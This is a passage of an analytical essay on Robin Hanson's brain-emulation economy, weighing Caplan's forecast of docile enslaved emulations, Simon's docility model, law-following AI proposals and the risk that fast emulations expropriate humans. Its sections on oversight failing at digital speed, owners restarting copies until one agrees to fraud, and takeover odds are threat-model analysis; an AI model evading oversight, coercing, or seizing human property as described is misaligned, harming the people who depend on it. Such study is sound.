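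Even a force that began by defending a liberal constitution would have trouble when the constitution changed. Officers restored every morning from a state saved fifty years earlier would wake up believing in the law as it stood then. Somebody would have to tell them about each amendment and court ruling since, and they would have no memories of their own to check the account against. If they trusted it too readily, whoever briefed them on the constitution could get them to enforce a false version of it, but officers who were too suspicious might refuse to enforce an amendment that the public had lawfully adopted.

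## Obedient workers and the people who own them

Shulman's police would obey whoever chose and briefed them. Bryan Caplan thinks most ordinary workers would be similarly obedient. In a series of blog posts debating *The Age of Em* with Hanson in 2016, he predicted that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". If he is right, an emulated accountant's honesty would matter less than its owner's.

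### Caplan's argument

Caplan thinks sympathy evolved to help humans cooperate with one another, so most people and their courts would not regard emulations as human. On Econlib, he adds that people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. He argues that humans would also decide from the start whose brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake. With no moral or legal barrier, they would choose whatever paid best, which could be slavery.

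Caplan argues that, apart from morals and law, an owner would hold back only because he doesn't know how much a worker can do. His example on Econlib (2016) is an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output, and then has to kill nine in ten. Copying would remove this uncertainty, because an owner could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and see what they achieved. Every later copy would have to match that performance or suffer horrible pain.

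Owners would seldom need to carry out the threat if they chose docile originals. Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them into compliance. He also sees little reason for the arrangement to end, since treating emulations well would cost more and more as their economy grew, and workers chosen for docility would be unlikely to rebel. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, in which humans are rich and nobody suffers.

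Test copies would show how able an accountant is, but whether it meets a quota also depends on the work. Suppose a file takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of half an hour because some clients keep poor records, and the owner allows 42 hours for each week's 40 files. An accountant working as hard as possible will still miss the quota in about one week in four. If the owner instead judges a year's work of 2,000 files, with the same 5 per cent allowance, only about four such accountants in a million will miss it. The threat therefore works best on workers who last long enough for the owner to measure them, and poorly on the short-lived copies that Hanson expects to do most of the work.

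### What the first volunteers could demand

Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans destroy the brain, so the people scanned either regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or are killed against their will. Anyone who shared Caplan's doubts about whether emulations are conscious would presumably see the scan as death and refuse it. The volunteers would therefore care what happened to their copies, and the best of them could insist on contracts to protect those copies.

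Such contracts do little to protect an emulation unless courts will enforce them, and Caplan assumes from the start that courts would not. Hanson concedes in *The Future of Slavery*, his review of the economic research, that the supply of willing people hardly matters. If slavery is legal and somebody enslaves even one productive emulation, its copies could fill a slave sector. The volunteers' expectations may shape how the emulated economy starts, but a single broken promise could be enough to defeat those expectations.

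### How much an owner would gain

Hanson's stronger argument is that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves, and this also applies to stolen copies. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who points out that enslaving a man is pointless unless his wage as a free worker would be well above the cost of his food, housing and clothing. Serfdom had withered away in Europe by 1300, when the continent was crowded and wages were low. It took hold in Russia mainly in the sixteenth century, when gunpowder opened the steppe to settlement and labour became scarce. Hanson applies this to emulations. If one costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, a hidden slave earns its owner $90 a year. He therefore warns that a minimum wage for emulations would increase the temptation to enslave them.

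Caplan's own lecture notes support the principle. In a passage that a reader quotes on Econlib (2012), he writes that slaves have a price because the owner keeps the difference between the market wage and the cost of upkeep.

How much this protects emulations depends on how close wages come to subsistence. Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, asks in his review of Hanson's book whether wages would be 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at the higher figure. Suppose hardware for one accountant costs $100 a day, and resentment makes an enslaved accountant produce 3 per cent less than a free one. If free accountants earn $101 a day, the owner of an enslaved one loses about $2 a day. If they earn $150, the owner makes $45.50, and output would have to fall by a third before slavery stopped being profitable.

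Even when wages are low, people would still have a motive for slavery if threats made emulations more productive. If a threatened accountant produced 5 per cent more than a free one, its owner would make about $6 a day even at the lower wage, and could outbid free accountants for hardware. When margins are this thin, whichever arrangement gets more work out of each machine takes over. We therefore can't settle the dispute by looking at wages unless we also know whether fear improves the work. The argument from wages is weakest at the very beginning, when emulations are scarce and each could earn as much as the human it replaces.

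### Whether fear improves the work

Hanson's review treats slavery as a bundle of rights over a person's pain, actions and income, which owners have divided in different ways. Under what he calls full control, owners dictated nearly everything and used pain freely, as with galley rowers and cotton pickers. Mixed control was more common for domestic slaves and complex jobs. Slaves under mixed control decided many details for themselves, rarely suffered pain and kept some of the income. Other slaves chose their own work and lodgings but owed regular payments, like debtors. Owners could also sell their rights to the slaves or the slaves' friends for a ransom.

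He expects most emulated jobs to be complex, which would make full control inefficient. For these jobs he thinks debt would be good enough, since slavery harms motivation. Poor people have sometimes sold themselves into slavery to avoid starving, but an emulation short of money could run more slowly and stay free.

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) supports part of this. In its model, pain suits work that mainly needs effort, and rewards suit work that needs care. The colonial silver mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, fit this model. Unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, slaves used more careful methods to extract precious metal from river deposits, and an unusually large number of them gained their freedom. Accounting clearly depends more on care than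 on effort, as the more careful mining did.

Caplan objects that modern research on motivation is based on people who can quit. An employer who threatened them with pain would lose them, so the absence of torture in offices is weak evidence of how it would affect workers who can't leave. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. The example shows that frightened people can do very complex work, but not that fear made them better at it, because they also received honours and privileges for success and many believed their country needed the bomb. Caplan accepts that forced labour under Stalin and Hitler was normally unproductive, but he attributes this to the camps' main aim of crushing enemies.

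Emulation would make it easy to test whether threats or bonuses produce better work. A firm could run a thousand copies of an accountant under threat and a thousand with a bonus, then compare their speed and errors. The answer could easily differ between trades, and Hanson accepts that full control would probably be the efficient choice in some jobs.

### What slave buyers paid for

Hanson also doubts that owners would want docile workers. Slave buyers in the American South paid more for men, people with light skin or a craft, and slaves guaranteed against illness or running away. They paid less for older slaves and those whose owners had chosen to sell. Hanson found no data on docility itself. Personality researchers group docility with passivity, which is mainly associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he adds that the most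 productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and he asks Caplan to cite research that says otherwise.

The prices are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Buyers paid extra for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which is close to a guarantee of docility. They paid less for slaves whose owners chose to sell, perhaps because they feared hidden faults, of which rebelliousness would be an obvious one. The link with neuroticism is only an average across many people, and a firm needs just one original who is docile, calm and good at accounting.

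The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrects other parts of the review. Hanson put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South, but they made up at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. Ten per cent is closer to the figure for the whole United States. Hansen adds that historians don't regard indentured servants as slaves, and that the South had well-developed credit markets, which financed the purchase of slaves.

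Those credit markets are a problem for Hanson's forecast. He suggests two possible reasons why plantation owners did not turn their slaves into debtors: credit markets failed, or full control produced more. If credit worked well, it is more likely that owners could have used debt but chose slavery because it paid better. Econlib's history of American slavery reports that owners earned average returns of 8 to 10 per cent, comparable to other investments of the time, so competition did not drive slavery out of work that suited it.

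### An owner who checks once a day

In a comment on Caplan's post, McCluskey doubts that human owners could supervise emulations at all. An owner who checked on ordinary workers once a day in human time would see them only every three or four years of the workers' subjective time, about as often as a shipowner a few centuries ago saw the crews of the longest voyages. For the fastest managers, the gap would be more like millennia. McCluskey also doubts that owners would know workers' abilities as exactly as Caplan assumes, unless tasks stayed much the same throughout those years.

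The amount of work would be as great a problem as its speed. If a million accountants run at a thousand times human speed, they do a billion days' work in one human day. An owner who reads the records of 100 of those days sees one in ten million. Emulated overseers could keep up, but somebody would have to watch them too. McCluskey thinks they would sympathise with the workers for the same reasons human managers do. He expects firms under close human control to be too static to compete with firms that give their managers more discretion, or with companies founded by emulations.

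In an Econlib post that checks five random pages of Hanson's book, Caplan compares human owners to chief executives, who don't follow the details but are ultimately in control. Human shareholders keep their property without watching anyone work, but they rely on courts, auditors and managers who operate at human speed. If the managers are emulations, they could spend eight subjective years reorganizing the firm while an owner is away for a weekend.

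Slavery could survive such absences, as it did on plantations whose owners lived far away. Hanson's review notes that distant ownership often made treatment worse, because managers were rewarded for immediate production and some worked slaves to death. McCluskey's objection is a stronger argument against the idea that a human would give the orders, because a docile accountant would take most of its instructions from an emulated manager whom no human had examined for years.

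Neither economist proves his forecast. Caplan admits on Econlib (2016) that no standard theory predicts whose brains people would copy, yet his own forecast depends on the answer. He also does not show that people would feel no sympathy for software that begs for its life in a friend's voice. Hanson does not show that the protections given to the first volunteers would last, or that threats would fail with workers who can't quit.

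### Who decides to break the law

Selecting for obedience moves the decision to break a rule from the worker to whoever gives the orders. Suppose 100 owners have 10,000 accountants each, and five order theirs to make false entries. If the accountants are obedient, 50,000 of them will falsify accounts. If nine in ten would refuse an unlawful order, only 5,000 will. Selecting for obedience reduces offences only if the owners are more honest than the accountants would otherwise have been.

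Obedience could make enforcement easier, because a government would have to deter perhaps 100 owners with property and long lives instead of a million copies, many of which will end by the evening. But it would need to prove that the owner was responsible, and an owner can get false accounts without asking for them. If an accountant can honestly complete 100 files a week, an owner can demand 110 and threaten anyone who falls short. The accountants will probably skip checks or invent figures, and investigators will find no order to do so. Docile workers are also unlikely to report their owner.

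An emulation that nobody owns may not be much freer to refuse an unlawful order than one that is owned. An emulated accountant that rents its hardware by the day and has almost no savings may have to make a false entry for its main client or stop running. The dispute about slavery matters a great deal for the welfare of emulations, but rent or debt could produce some of the same obedience to unlawful orders.

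### How teachable people come to bear costs for others

In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), the economist Herbert Simon modeled why obedience might spread even when it harms the people who obey. He uses "docile" to mean disposed to be taught. Docile people accept instruction, advice and commands without checking each one, because nobody has the time or knowledge to check everything. They gain useful skills and other people's support, but they also pick up some habits that do them more harm than good, because they can't easily tell these from the useful ones.

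Simon measures success by number of offspring:

docile person: X + d − c + b(c)p

selfish person: X + b(c)p

In Simon's model, a docile person and a selfish person would each have X offspring without social influence. Being teachable adds d to the docile person's number, and the sacrifices that society demands subtract c. Those sacrifices add b(c)p to everyone's number, including selfish people's, where b(c) is what one docile person contributes and p is the share of people who are docile. Docile people therefore have d − c more offspring than selfish people, so they become more common as long as they gain more from instruction than they lose through sacrifices. Simon calls the sacrifices a "tax" and notes that a society can raise it as docile people become more common.

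The model applies to emulations if the number of copies replaces the number of offspring. Suppose accountants who accept instruction grow in number 5 per cent faster per round of copying because they learn new procedures quickly. Their owners also order them to make false entries, which creates a 2 per cent chance each round that a regulator bans their saved state. Their expected growth per round relative to independent accountants is then 1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.029. After 100 rounds, their expected number relative to independent accountants is about 17 times what it was, despite the bans.

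In Simon's account, competition between societies favours sacrifices that help a society grow. If firms compete instead, the same process favours sacrifices that help the firm, including some that harm everyone outside it. Simon observes that many people are already loyal to organisations out of all proportion to what they receive in return.

Simon's definition of docility also explains part of the disagreement between Hanson and Caplan. Hanson looked up a personality trait that includes being submissive and dependent, and found that it probably lowers productivity. Docility in Simon's sense includes the ability to learn from others, which almost any employer would value. A firm that selected accountants for quick learning could get obedience as a side effect, even if it thought submissive people made poor workers.

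The model depends on instructions being worth following. *Simon's Selection Theory*, a later review, identifies the assumption that organisations know better than individuals as critical. A firm probably knows more about tax procedure than an individual accountant does, but it may know less about a particular client's books. Copying could also weaken the tax on docile people. A clan could learn which instructions reduce earnings by having one copy follow an instruction while another ignores it, although owners who controlled the copying could prevent this.

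Teachable people can also learn to obey the law. Gintis (2004) builds on Simon's idea with a model in which people internalise norms, so that breaking them causes guilt or shame. Norms that disadvantage the individual can then "hitchhike" on a general tendency to absorb useful ones. A copy of someone who has spent 40 years absorbing respect for the law starts with that respect. But if the copy is still highly teachable, it may absorb its owner's views just as readily. A firm that wanted law-abiding accountants would therefore need people who had learned easily when young and had since become stubborn.

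### Workers who refuse unlawful orders

Several legal scholars want to build this kind of stubbornness into AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that agents as competent as human experts could do many things that would be illegal if a human did them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises their proposal that an agent should refuse an illegal act even when the act would serve the person it works for. They base this on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents must obey the law whatever their employers want. Otherwise, employers could profit from harm their agents did to others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly recommends training agents to be loyal except where loyalty would break the law.

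In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant asked to book a hotel room. The assistant should not blackmail the hotelier or hack the booking system to get a lower price, even if the user wouldn't mind. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), an agent that took an "internal point of view" towards the law would comply even without sanctions. Such an agent would be very close to a law-abiding emulation, except that a developer would have to train the attitude into an AI agent, whereas a firm could scan a human who already has it.

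It would be hard to get anyone to pay for a worker that refuses unlawful orders. An owner who can judge each case gives such an order only when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. An accountant that refuses those orders costs the owner money, and it saves nothing by being willing to refuse unprofitable ones, because the owner would not have given them. If wages are only 1 per cent above subsistence and the accountant also refuses some lawful work by mistake, losing even 2 per cent of its income could leave it unable to pay for its hardware.

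Owners who can't watch their firms have a better reason to buy an emulated accountant who refuses to commit fraud. A manager left alone for three subjective years may order fraud to meet a target and leave the owner to pay the penalty. An accountant who refuses the order protects the owner, and this protection is worth more the faster the firm runs.

Lenders might also charge less to a company whose accountant can't be ordered to lie. If the company borrows $10 million at a rate half a percentage point lower, it saves $50,000 a year, five times the $10,000 gain from the false filing in the earlier example. But the bank has to be sure that this accountant keeps the books, and that the company doesn't bring in a more obedient one at the end of the year.

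Governments could require law-abiding workers in jobs where lawbreaking would mainly harm the public. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that no AI agent should be given government power without proof that it will obey the law, even when told to break it. The same requirement would make sense for emulated police and tax inspectors, though a government that wanted to break the law would have a strong reason to waive the requirement.

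Even a worker who reliably refuses unlawful orders offers limited protection against misuse if its owner controls the saved state. The owner can end the copy that refused, restart it with no memory of the request, and reword the order until a copy agrees. To prevent this, each copy would need a way to report an unlawful order to someone outside the firm before its owner could end it.

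## What follows for human property, safety and the economy

If, as Hanson expects, humans could no longer earn wages, nearly all of them would depend on emulated workers keeping the law. If an emulation can do a person's daily work on hardware that costs $1 a day, no employer has a reason to pay the person more than $1 a day. Humans would have to live on what they own, such as shares, land and computers, or on taxes and gifts from people who own such things.

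Owners could become much richer. Hanson forecasts that total human wealth will rise fast even as the human share of all wealth falls. Suppose humans own everything at the start of a year in which the economy doubles every month, but their holdings double only ten times. By the end of the year they own a quarter of the economy, and someone who started with $100,000 has about $102 million. Caplan, on Econlib, puts the chance that emulations would make the economy double monthly at one in a million, and calls that generous, because he expects faster growth to keep running into new bottlenecks, including zoning. Hanson replies that farming and industry once overcame similar obstacles.

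Emulations would keep the records of who owned this wealth, however fast it grew. Suppose the emulations managing a human's savings divert 0.1 per cent each subjective year, a loss that few clients would notice. If they run at a thousand times human speed, they experience a thousand subjective years in one human year, after which the owner has 37 per cent of what honest managers would have left. Ordinary embezzlement could therefore ruin human owners without any revolt or change in the law.

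### Sharing a law or sharing values

Hanson thinks people should care more about whether their successors keep a shared law than about whether those successors share human values. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he describes asking his students what sort of robots they would like in future. Most wanted weak, stupid, low-status robots. Most experts at a workshop were willing to accept powerful robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson believes both groups missed the main point, the importance of a shared law.

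Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Few would look for a nation of short, sickly people or study a survey of each nation's values. Most would want friends, useful goods at low prices, and safety from theft and violence. Someone choosing a country to retire in would worry less about finding work but would still want these things, and humans living among far more capable minds would be like those retirees. Hanson adds the condition that the successors use the same law among themselves as they use with humans, so that anyone who weakened the protection of human property would also weaken their own.

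In principle, a successor that sincerely wanted humans to flourish would be better than one that merely traded with them. But hardly anyone except the people who chose or built a mind could tell what it wanted, and everybody else would have to trust them. It is much easier to check whether a mind follows rules. A court can establish whether a bank's accountant moved January's sales into December, but not whether the accountant cares about the depositors. People already control companies with rules about pollution or working hours instead of trying to judge their motives. This argument for law fails if one mind, or one superorganism, becomes too powerful for anybody to enforce a law against it, because its values would then be the only protection humans had.

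The comparison with retirement also leaves out politics. A retiree can move again if the law changes, but humans could not easily leave an emulated economy. If a trillion emulations could vote, eight billion humans would have 0.8 per cent of the votes, and less than 0.001 per cent if votes were weighted by speed and the emulations ran a thousand times faster. A legislature could pass a valid law confiscating human property, and law-abiding accountants would carry it out. Hanson accepts that people in a democracy might worry about how large numbers of immigrants would vote. Humans would therefore need workers who obey the law, and also either lawmakers who care about humans or a constitution that is very hard to amend.

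Hanson has also accused people who worry about AI of wanting too much control over the values that shape the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

### The chance of losing everything

Caplan tried to estimate how long human property would last. Hanson says that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Suppose that makes 100 generations, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity. The chance that at least one of them does so is

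1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 0.39

or about 40 per cent per human year. Caplan concluded that in the world Hanson describes, emulations would probably wipe humans out within a year. That goes beyond his figures. On his assumptions, the chance of expropriation passes one half only after about 138 generations, or nearly 17 months, and people who lose their property may survive on charity. The estimate is also a criticism of Hanson's forecast, not part of Caplan's own, in which docile workers are unlikely to rebel.

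In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" rather than telling people not to worry. He hoped emulations would be reluctant to rob or kill humans if both relied on the same legal, financial and political systems and had many direct social ties. He added that he can say little about what happens after the era of emulations, which might last a year or two. This answers the charge that he was too reassuring, but it does not dispute Caplan's calculation. Caplan replied that he was not asking for guarantees and wanted to know what was wrong with the calculation.

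The result depends heavily on assumptions that neither of them defends. One is the length of a generation. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argues that an emulation's career would typically last a subjective century or more. At a thousand times human speed, careers that long allow only ten generations of workers a year. The calculation also assumes that each generation's risk is the same and independent of the others. If we do not know how good the emulations' institutions will be, the risks are linked, because a system that has protected property for 50 generations is probably one of the sound ones.

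| Risk of expropriation | Chance within one human year | Chance within two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent per generation, 100 generations a year (Caplan) | 39 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent per generation, 10 generations a year | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| A one in ten chance that institutions are bad and the risk is 5 per cent per generation; otherwise no risk | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
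| 0.5 per cent at first, falling by a twentieth each generation | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent at first, rising by a fiftieth each generation | 79 per cent | Almost certain |

Every row assumes a 0.5 per cent risk in the first generation, and all but the second assume 100 generations a year. The third and fourth rows show that the total risk need not keep growing. The risk in each generation could fall if respect for property became a habit, or rise if emulations forgot the humans they came from. Saved states would slow this forgetting, since a worker restarted from a state saved soon after the scan would still remember a human sister.

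Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations occurred at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. They conclude that human security needs "ultra-stable" peace and economic protections. On Caplan's figures, fifty human years would contain 5,000 generations, so keeping the risk of a breakdown over that period to 1 per cent would require a risk of about one in 500,000 per generation.

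Slower economic growth would reduce human investors' returns but not this danger, because the risk in the calculation depends on how fast emulations live. If Caplan is right about growth and Hanson is right about speed, humans would face much the same chance of losing their property for a far smaller gain.

Hanson advises people to diversify their investments. Suppose a human divides her savings among ten cities with separate courts, and each city has an independent 39 per cent chance of seizing human property. Her chance of losing everything is less than one in 10,000, though on average she still loses 39 per cent of her savings. Diversification would help much less if one city seized property without being punished and the others copied it.

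### Competition and the traits that do not pay

Even if humans kept their property, the minds around them might lose much of what made them human. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagines uploaded minds competing without regulation in a world where play, art and love take up time and earn nothing. Minds that gave these things up would have more resources to copy themselves. Some might also hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software, until nobody in a highly complex economy was conscious.

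The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016) applied the worry to emulations in his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*. He expects firms to give workers the equivalent of stimulants, targeted only at the brain regions where they help. An accountant whose mind wandered to philosophy would get a larger dose. Employers might also control a worker's reward centre, which he considers worse than slavery. He imagines such workers as a step towards an economy in which software runs the firms, banks and investment funds, and firms produce only for one another.

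In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander considers why that might not happen. Firms exist to sell things to people, or to other firms that do, and the original investors are human. A mining-robot company and a steel company could trade with each other forever without serving anybody, but no human would have a reason to pay for that. He still worries about a long chain of firms in which each serves the next slightly imperfectly. If each of 100 firms passed on 99 per cent of what the customer wanted, the chain would deliver 37 per cent of it. He also expects fully automated firms to have only the ethical qualms that somebody programmed into them. Emulations' qualms come with the scan, but a competitor could still weaken those qualms.

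Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human traits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so repairing and reusing them makes more sense than discarding them. Breaks raise productivity even among motivated workers. Letting the mind wander helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities, and people who concentrate only on their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who cultivate relationships. He points out that Alexander, who writes long essays while working a demanding medical job, is the kind of worker an emulated economy would want to copy, even without drugs.

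This is a good reply for sociability and curiosity, but it is less convincing for conscience. Conscience is rewarded largely because other people cannot see everything we do and have to trust us. An employer that can test a saved state a million times and send in police copies needs that trust less. The methods that would make emulations obey the law could therefore reduce the market value of conscience, which makes people obey the law when nobody is watching.

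Bostrom thought that only a singleton, or single authority, could reliably control this kind of evolution. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* allows for more possibilities. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and cites the rise of agriculture as a change that nobody chose. A world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could in principle stop the competition. The defensive advantage would let a society keep values that make it less competitive without fear of conquest. Assadi finds it hard to see what could stop the competition without at least one of these three conditions.

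As a more modest safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of a change and veto it. An accountant saved before a series of tweaks could notice that its successor no longer minded a false entry. This works only if the owner has to obey the veto. A firm that ignored vetoes might gain an advantage over firms that obeyed them, so somebody would have to enforce them on every firm.

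### What governments could do beforehand

Choosing the first minds carefully is probably the easiest policy to carry out, because there would be few scans to supervise. Hanson expects the first people scanned, and the first cities to host emulations, to gain a lasting advantage. Bostrom and Shulman recommend creating minds that are likely to approve of having been created and whose preferences do not conflict strongly with those of the existing population. But if a government screened the first 100 originals and firms then scanned 900 more without screening, 90% of clans would be unscreened. The policy would mainly delay the risks unless it also covered later scans and tweaks.

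Limits on copying would do more, and some other policies could not work without them. An emulation that doubled its numbers every day would outnumber humanity after 33 days. If every copy had a vote and a basic income, the copies could win any election and bankrupt any welfare system. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that societies would have to regulate the mass production of minds or give up one person, one vote. They also argue that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction almost at once. They suggest that copies made by illegal mass replication might get less political power than similar minds created in other ways.

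Such limits would also keep wages above subsistence, so an honest accountant could afford to turn away a crooked client. But the limits would make it more profitable to run stolen or enslaved copies, and governments would have to monitor every privately owned computer able to run a mind. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

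Hanson recommends mixing the institutions of humans and emulations. If a human pension fund and an emulated clan hold the same shares through the same bank, a court cannot easily cancel one claim without casting doubt on the other. This might restrain even those who could easily seize property because, as Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights*, everyone fears being next if expropriation becomes normal. But governments have often robbed one ethnic group while protecting everyone else's property, and humans would be easy to single out because they are so slow. Retired emulations would be slow too, though. Alexander notes that they would also live on savings and might gain disproportionate political power, as pensioners have today. Humans would be safer if the law put them in the same category as these retirees.

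Joint control of the police would also help. Bostrom and Shulman say that several groups in society should supervise any automated security force. Humans could be one of those groups, but they would be too slow to respond to an alarm themselves, so they would have to appoint fast representatives and rely on them to be honest.

Rights for digital minds could give them something to lose from disorder. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AI systems are now likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disable or destroy the other, however destructive the fight. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that both sides gain from many small exchanges. *Beyond Control*, a commentary on the article, explains that simple promises of peace are more fragile than this arrangement,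 because a slight shift in the balance of power could make attacking worthwhile again.

The argument should apply to emulations, but trade protects humans only while they have something to sell. A clan gains little from keeping the peace with people whose labour is worth $1 a day. Humans would mainly offer capital, which a thief could take without their cooperation. Their protection would then depend mostly on the fear of setting a precedent.

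*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give every protected AI system an inalienable right to own the data that defines it and the computing power it needs to exist. It predicts that human and digital citizens would share an interest in suppressing any system that tries to seize control. An emulated accountant with such a right could stop an employer from repeatedly restarting it until one copy agreed to commit fraud. That would remove a serious obstacle to hiring workers who refuse unlawful orders. But somebody has to pay for the hardware. If every new copy had a permanent claim to computing power, nobody could make a short-lived copy, and an emulation could impose costs on everyone else by copying itself. The paper doesn't settle how the law should count minds that can be copied.

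Consent alone would not be enough to protect emulations. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a mind capable of informed consent should not have to work without it, but they warn that copies of one unusually compliant person could become "an enormous exploited underclass". They also propose keeping saved states of early AI systems so that society can later compensate them for restrictions it imposed for safety. A promise of later compensation might also make the first emulations more willing to accept limits on copying.

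Bostrom and Shulman argue that none of this requires humans to keep most of the world's wealth. They compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds that benefit more from them than humans do, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and the digital minds the rest. Measured by everyone's total welfare, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving humans nothing. To ordinary humans, it might be more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because total resources would be vast. If emulations accepted this reasoning, they would gain almost nothing by taking the last 0.01 per cent.

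### If AI does most of the work first

Hanson was still presenting his scenario in 2026, although AI has advanced much faster than it assumes. His fullest defence of it is *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, where he argues that old technologies often survive for a long time beside better ones, as walking has survived cars. An old technology keeps more of its use when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies from task to task.

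To illustrate his rule, suppose AI does the typical task at a tenth of an emulation's cost. Suppose also that the logarithm of this cost ratio follows a bell curve across tasks, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of ten. Emulations are then cheaper for about 16 per cent of tasks. If AI does the typical task at a thousandth of the cost, they are cheaper for about 0.1 per cent. If the LessWrong memo is right that each emulation would need 20,000 advanced chips, even 0.1 per cent looks too high.

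Hanson believes emulations would win back many jobs that humans had lost to software, because brains would then run on hardware as good as the software's. He also thinks brains integrate their abilities better than conventional software does. He considers the scenario useful even if emulations earn only 10 per cent of world income, and gives it an 80 per cent chance of being a useful guide. He thinks the main threat to this forecast is one team inventing AI that does nearly all mental work better than anyone else, which he calls a crazy scenario. But many firms improving AI together could also produce software that does nearly everything more cheaply, leaving emulations with just as little to do.

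*What Will Remain for People to Do* gives three reasons why humans might keep some paid work when AI does everything better. Humans may have a comparative advantage in the tasks where AI outperforms them least, customers may prefer a human, and some decisions may call for a human's moral judgement. Comparative advantage helps emulations much less than it helps humans. A human who works for $1 a day takes no chips away from AI, whereas an emulation runs on chips that could run AI instead, so its work has to be worth more than what the AI would have produced.

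The other two reasons could apply to emulations if the public accepted them as people. Clients might want a counsellor or priest who had once lived a human life, and a country might require its judges, trustees and guardians to be humans or copies of humans. Trustworthiness would be a major reason to hire them. A family that had known an accountant for thirty years might pay for an emulation of her to check the AI that manages its savings. They would know how she had behaved during a divorce, a recession and a tax investigation, while the AI would have a much shorter record.

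However, anyone who controls the file can alter the accountant. A discussion of AI chief executives at Understanding AI raises the same problem, that people will deal differently with a boss whose software somebody can modify and whose conversations somebody can read. One commenter replies that a vendor with enough reputation at stake might make an AI executive more trustworthy than a human one. Emulations would need similar guarantees. A clan could publish a digital fingerprint of the accountant's tested state so clients could check that nobody had altered it, but an AI company could do that too. The emulation's remaining advantage would be that its human original is known, which is worth little if the scan failed to reproduce her scruples.

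In such a market, selection would favour honesty more than it does in Hanson's scenario. AI would do the work in which speed is most valuable, and customers would hire emulations partly for their character, so a clan could lose most of its business after a single proven fraud. But emulations would have much less influence on whether humans kept their property, because AI systems would manage most of the accounts. Hanson's argument for a shared law would still apply, because it was about robots of every kind. His hope that social ties would protect humans would be weaker, because the AI managing the accounts would have no human relatives to remember.
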